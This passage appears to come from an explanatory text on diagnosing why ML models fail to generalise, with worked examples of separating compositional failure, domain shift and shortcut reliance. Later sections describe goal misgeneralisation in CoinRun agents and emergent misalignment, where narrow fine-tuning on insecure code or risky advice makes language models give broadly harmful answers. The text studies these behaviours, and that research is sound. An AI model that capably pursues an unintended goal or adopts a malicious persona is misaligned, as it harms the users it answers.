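The failure may fit another category, depending on its cause. The model may rely on the shortcut of using every number in a problem, which would also explain errors on the irrelevant clauses in the GSM-Symbolic study. Or it may be unused to problems that mix mathematics with personal finance, which would be a domain shift. A tester can separate these explanations by adding a reminder to save money with no number in it, then a remark on another subject that does contain a number. Errors that occur only with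 numbers point to the shortcut, while errors with any remark about money point to the domain shift.

Testing the model on a random sample of similar sentences shows how much the failure depends on the search. Suppose the model's error rate is 2% on plain problems and 20% with the sentence found by the search. If randomly chosen sentences about money give 3%, ordinary users will rarely meet the problem, though an attacker can still exploit it. If they give 18%, the model has a general weakness to sentences of this kind.

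### A larger instance of a familiar task

A longer route or a bigger puzzle usually requires applying the same rule more times, so a failure on one looks compositional. But the input and output are also longer than in training while the task stays the same, which fits the definition of domain shift.

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested new places and longer routes separately in their ICLR paper *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*. They trained small transformers from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. The models first learned the layout of all the maps from random walks, then trained on shortest routes from one map. Given only the names of a start and an end point, the models had to write the complete list of moves without a chain of thought.

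On the other maps, the models found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the routes were no longer than those in training. The random walks used in pretraining had covered these maps, but the fine-tuning data had not. On longer routes, success fell sharply on both the familiar map and the others. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which describes the same kind of test, calls success on new maps systematicity and success on longer routes productivity, so it treats both as compositional. One could also call a new map a new domain, because the source of the inputs changes while the task stays the same.

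To find out why longer routes failed, Tong and colleagues cut each one into halves short enough to be familiar and tested them separately.

| Result | Routes of 21–30 moves | Routes of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves correct when tested separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route correct, among routes with both halves correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

Errors on the halves explain only part of the decline. If the model could always join two halves that it had solved, it would have completed at least 79.6% of the longest routes, but it completed 53.0%. Tong and colleagues conclude that the model cannot reliably apply its own rule over a longer sequence. However, cutting a route in half also gives the model an intermediate point that it would otherwise have to find. The model may therefore fail on the full route because it cannot plan towards a distant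 goal, rather than because it cannot join two short routes.

The training data that helped with new maps also differed from the data that helped with longer routes. For new maps, it helped most to train on many different pairs of start and end points. With a small training budget, one solution for each of many pairs gave 94% success, while 32 solutions for each of fewer pairs gave 82%. This variety did not prevent failure on longer routes. Adding routes of 32 or 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, raised success on routes of 30 moves to nearly 90%. Adding many more routes of 22 or 24 moves helped little, and adding routes of 80 moves made the model worse. The routes of 32 or 34 moves put 30 moves within the range of training lengths, so the improvement does not show that the model could go beyond its training.

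Reinforcement learning did not exceed the best result of supervised fine-tuning. Generating ten routes and choosing the shortest raised the scores, but they still declined with length. These were small models that had to answer at once, so the results are weak evidence about large models that can plan in a chain of thought.

In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) varied the size of abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each of three models on grids of up to 15 × 15 cells and another on grids larger than 16 × 16, using the same 123 families of rules for both. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right.

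| Model | Trained on small, tested on small | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| T5Gemma | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% | 45.0% |

Accumulated errors could explain the fall in accuracy from 68.5% on small grids to 24.3% on large ones. Suppose a typical small grid has 100 cells and a typical large one has 400. If errors in different cells are independent, 68.5% corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.6% per cell, which would give about 22% on large grids.

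The results in the opposite direction do not fit this explanation. By the same calculation, the copy of Qwen3 trained on large grids should have solved about 90% of the small puzzles, but it solved 51.4%. If it mostly fails by misunderstanding the rule rather than by getting single cells wrong, it should have scored about 65% on both sizes, which is still higher than its actual score. Small grids have fewer cells to get wrong, so an unfamiliar size seems to cause errors by itself, as in a domain shift. T5Gemma did better on small grids even after training on large ones, so for that model large grids are probably also harder. Nishat and colleagues did not estimate how much the results vary between training runs, and they tested only one model of each type.

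For a new task, a tester can take individual steps from a large instance and present each one alone. If the model fails at a step, the step's size or format is probably unfamiliar. If the model succeeds at every step, the failure is more likely to be compositional.

### The reversal curse

The reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to answer questions that give B and ask for A, is harder to classify. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model was right 96.7% of the time on questions that followed the order of the training sentence, such as who composed the work, but 0.1% of the time on reversed questions, such as what Uriah Hawthorne was known for. When the training sentences put the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained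 direction and 0.0% in reverse, where the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, nor did including other facts in both orders.

A language model's failure to reverse a learned fact does not meet the definition of a compositional failure, although one can argue that it does because the model can recall the fact and can reverse a statement in the prompt, but cannot do both together. The model must recall the fact before it can reverse it, and it fails at this first step because the question does not contain the words from which it learned to recall the fact.

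The case for domain shift is that only the order of the question has changed. But the new order requires the model to produce A from B, which training on "A is B" may never have taught it to do. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, using training methods that hide some words of a sentence and make the model fill them in. On the simplest of their data sets, these methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 99.5% or more. When they changed the training so that the model never had to predict A, accuracy fell to 0% on all three data sets where they tried this.

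Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that even the successful models probably store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, not as one fact they can retrieve in either direction. The models' internal representations of the two lay far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish the step between them from steps to some other facts, though a nonlinear link remains possible. If the entries are separate, the reversal curse resembles a gap in knowledge more than any of the four kinds of failure. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% by changing only the fine-tuning data, so the curse is not an unavoidable limit of next-token prediction.

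The evidence from facts about real people and places is less clear-cut. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave the correct parent 79% of the time. When they asked about the parents it had correctly identified, it named the celebrity child in only 33% of cases, so the gap for these pairs is 100% against 33%. But GPT-4's training data are undisclosed, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

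Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 newer models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could reproduce a fact when given the text before it. Of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce, it recalled 82.9% without thinking when the question followed the text's order and 74% when the question reversed it. Thinking narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice tests, so Calderon and colleagues argue that models have learned the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it.

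The multiple-choice result has a simpler explanation. If a question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club and offers Oasis as an option, the model can recall where Oasis first played and compare, which requires only the forward direction. Thinking may work the same way. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model that learned to propose possible answers and check each one against facts from its training. This helped with Berglund and colleagues' invented facts, but the model still did worse than when the facts were in the prompt. The gap for GPT-5 may also be small because some web pages state the same facts in the opposite order.

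### Why a new data set may not reveal a shortcut

Domain shift and reliance on spurious features overlap because researchers often use a data set from another source to check whether a model has learned a general rule. This check works only if the model's shortcut, its reliance on spurious features, fails on the new data. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether this condition holds in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying passage.

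They ranked the models by accuracy on five other data sets and, separately, by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, or the first name in the passage when the question begins with "who". To measure reliance on a shortcut, they divided the SQuAD test questions into those the shortcut answers correctly and those it does not, and calculated how much accuracy fell from the first group to the second.

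They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows how well the ranking by accuracy on each data set matched the ranking by average reliance on shortcuts, where less reliance ranks higher. It also shows how much one model, RoBERTa-Large, relied on the shortcuts after training on each data set.

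| Data set | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average fall in accuracy without the shortcut, after training on this data set |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (ordinary test) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

Ten models form 45 pairs, and a τ of 0.70 means the two rankings agree on the order of about 38 of them. A τ of 0.09 means they agree on about 25, little better than chance. So the ordinary SQuAD test was a much better guide to reliance on shortcuts than the out-of-distribution test on NaturalQuestions. T5-Large, for example, scored highest on NaturalQuestions, although three other models relied less on the shortcuts on average. With only ten models, τ between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the differences among the top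 four data sets may be due to chance.

Štefánik and colleagues partly attribute the poor agreement to shortcuts that the data sets share, which can let a model do well on the new data for the same wrong reason as on the old. The last column shows that models trained on the other data sets learn many of the same shortcuts, but it does not explain which data sets make good tests. Models trained on TriviaQA rely on shortcuts almost as strongly as those trained on SearchQA, yet TriviaQA's ranking agreed best with the shortcut ranking. The researchers suspect that format also matters. Passages in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions contain special separators or references, so a test on them may mostly measure how well a model handles these.

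The study covers older, specialised models and a single task, and the ten models' accuracy fell only modestly, by between 3.6% and 7.2% on average. But the problem it identifies does not depend on model size. A high score in a new domain is evidence against reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut gives wrong answers there.

### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

The four kinds describe wrong answers, but an agent that acts over many steps can also fail by competently doing the wrong thing. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the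 level, but generally ignored the coin.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent receives low reward in a new environment because it appears to pursue a different goal, though it still acts capably. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's behaviour: that it pursues some reward, or that it follows an arbitrary fixed program. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if it is more probable under the first explanation. If an agent instead dies or gets stuck because the level is unfamiliar, the failure is one of capability.

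The coin's position fits the definition of a spurious feature, since the right-hand end of the level predicts reward in training but not in the test. The usual remedy for spurious features also works here, as placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

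The separate name is still useful because it distinguishes failures in which the agent keeps its skills. A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong label, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause a bad outcome, which is why Langosco and colleagues consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence. Training may also leave the goal undetermined. In another of their experiments, agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, although training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

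A success rate alone may not show that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with ordinary training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin on the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive, not because it was trying to get the coin.

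### Narrow training with broad effects

In most of the failures so far, what a model learned did not carry over to new inputs, but it can also carry over too widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it misaligned in general, so that it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

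*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions draw out much more misalignment than others, and that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts which ones.

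The model answered these questions properly before the fine-tuning, so the new training caused the failure, not a lack of experience with such questions. Calling it domain shift would therefore be misleading, even though the questions differ from the fine-tuning data. More examples of insecure code would not help.

Underspecification is a better starting point, because a model can fit the fine-tuning data either by learning to write insecure code or by becoming malicious in general. Betley and colleagues' main control experiment supports this. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, which gives an innocent reason for writing it, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

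*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests why training selects the broader change. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct already has a small set of internal directions associated with a malicious persona. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the directions mediate the misalignment, but only in this one model.

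### Checks before choosing a category

A low score may also come from the test itself, so the test should be checked before any diagnosis. If the model saw the ordinary test's questions in training, a lower score on new questions may show only that the model can no longer rely on memorised answers, so both tests should use new questions. Several people should then answer the questions independently, especially the edited ones, so that the tester can remove any question without a clear correct answer.

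Output limits are the third possible cause. The tester should count how many responses stop early, are refusals or have a format that the scoring program rejects. The tester can also ask for an equally long output that requires no reasoning, such as a copy of a list. A model that cannot complete the copy may fail a long puzzle even if it can do the required reasoning.

After these checks, the tester can change one factor at a time.

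| Suspected failure | Comparison | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional failure | Single steps and the whole task, with the same style and size of input | The whole task fails more often than errors on the steps can explain |
| Domain shift | Equally difficult problems from the old and the new source, with the suspected shortcut equally useful in both | Accuracy is lower on the new source |
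| Reliance on a spurious feature | The same problems with and without the usual link between feature and answer | Errors increase and follow the feature |
| Adversarial brittleness | Inputs from a search and random inputs of the same kind | The model fails far more often on the inputs from the search |

For an agent, the tester should also record how it behaves when it fails and compare this with the behaviour of an agent that cannot see the goal. After fine-tuning, repeating unrelated questions that were asked before the training can reveal effects that have spread further than intended.

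### Separating a new domain from a broken shortcut

Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and most of the exclamation marks in its training data were in positive reviews. It does badly on reviews of kitchen appliances from another website. The cause might be the new subject, a different use of exclamation marks, or both. To find out which, the tester makes four sets of, say, 500 reviews each.

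| Reviews | Exclamation marks mostly in positive reviews | Exclamation marks equally common in both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 92% | 61% |
| Kitchen appliances | 90% | 60% |

The new subject alone lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points. With 500 reviews in each set, the standard error of that drop is about 1.8 points, so the drop may be due to chance. Breaking the shortcut lowers accuracy by 31 points, about 12 times its standard error. If the two effects add up, accuracy with both changes should be 92 − 2 − 31 = 59%, close to the observed 60%. Nearly all of the failure therefore comes from the shortcut.

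Someone who compared only the first and last of these results, 92% and 60%, might attribute the 32-point fall to the new subject, appliances. Collecting more appliance reviews would not help if they had the usual pattern of exclamation marks. Someone who tested only appliance reviews with that pattern would see a result of 90% and conclude that the model generalised well, which is the mistake that Štefánik and colleagues warn against.

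The combined drop in accuracy may not equal the sum of the separate drops. If the model scored 92% at first, 90% with the new subject, 88% with the shortcut broken and 60% with both, adding the separate drops would give an expected score of 86%. The extra loss of 26 points would suggest that the model can classify most film reviews without the shortcut but relies on it when the subject is unfamiliar. Either training on more appliance reviews or weakening the shortcut might then remove most of the errors.

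### Separating composition from errors on single steps

Now suppose a task has ten steps, and a model performs each one correctly 98% of the time when it appears alone. If errors are independent, the model should complete

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

of the tasks, but it completes only 55%. Dependence between errors cannot explain the gap, because it could lower the success rate only to 100% − 10 × 2% = 80%.

The model may still be less accurate at each step within the task than in the single-step test. To check, the tester takes inputs from real ten-step tasks, gives the model the correct results of all earlier steps, and asks only for the next one. An accuracy of about 94.2% per step would explain the 55% accuracy on the full task, because 0.942¹⁰ ≈ 55%. This would mean the model has trouble with unfamiliar steps, perhaps because the intermediate results are longer than the inputs in the single-step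 test, and needs practice on inputs of that kind.

If accuracy on individual steps remains at 98%, the model can do the steps but not the whole task. It may choose the wrong next step, lose an earlier result or give each step too little reasoning. Giving the model ten independent steps in one prompt can test the last possibility. If it does those well, the problem is probably in passing results from one step to the next, and training on whole tasks is more likely to help than more training on single steps.
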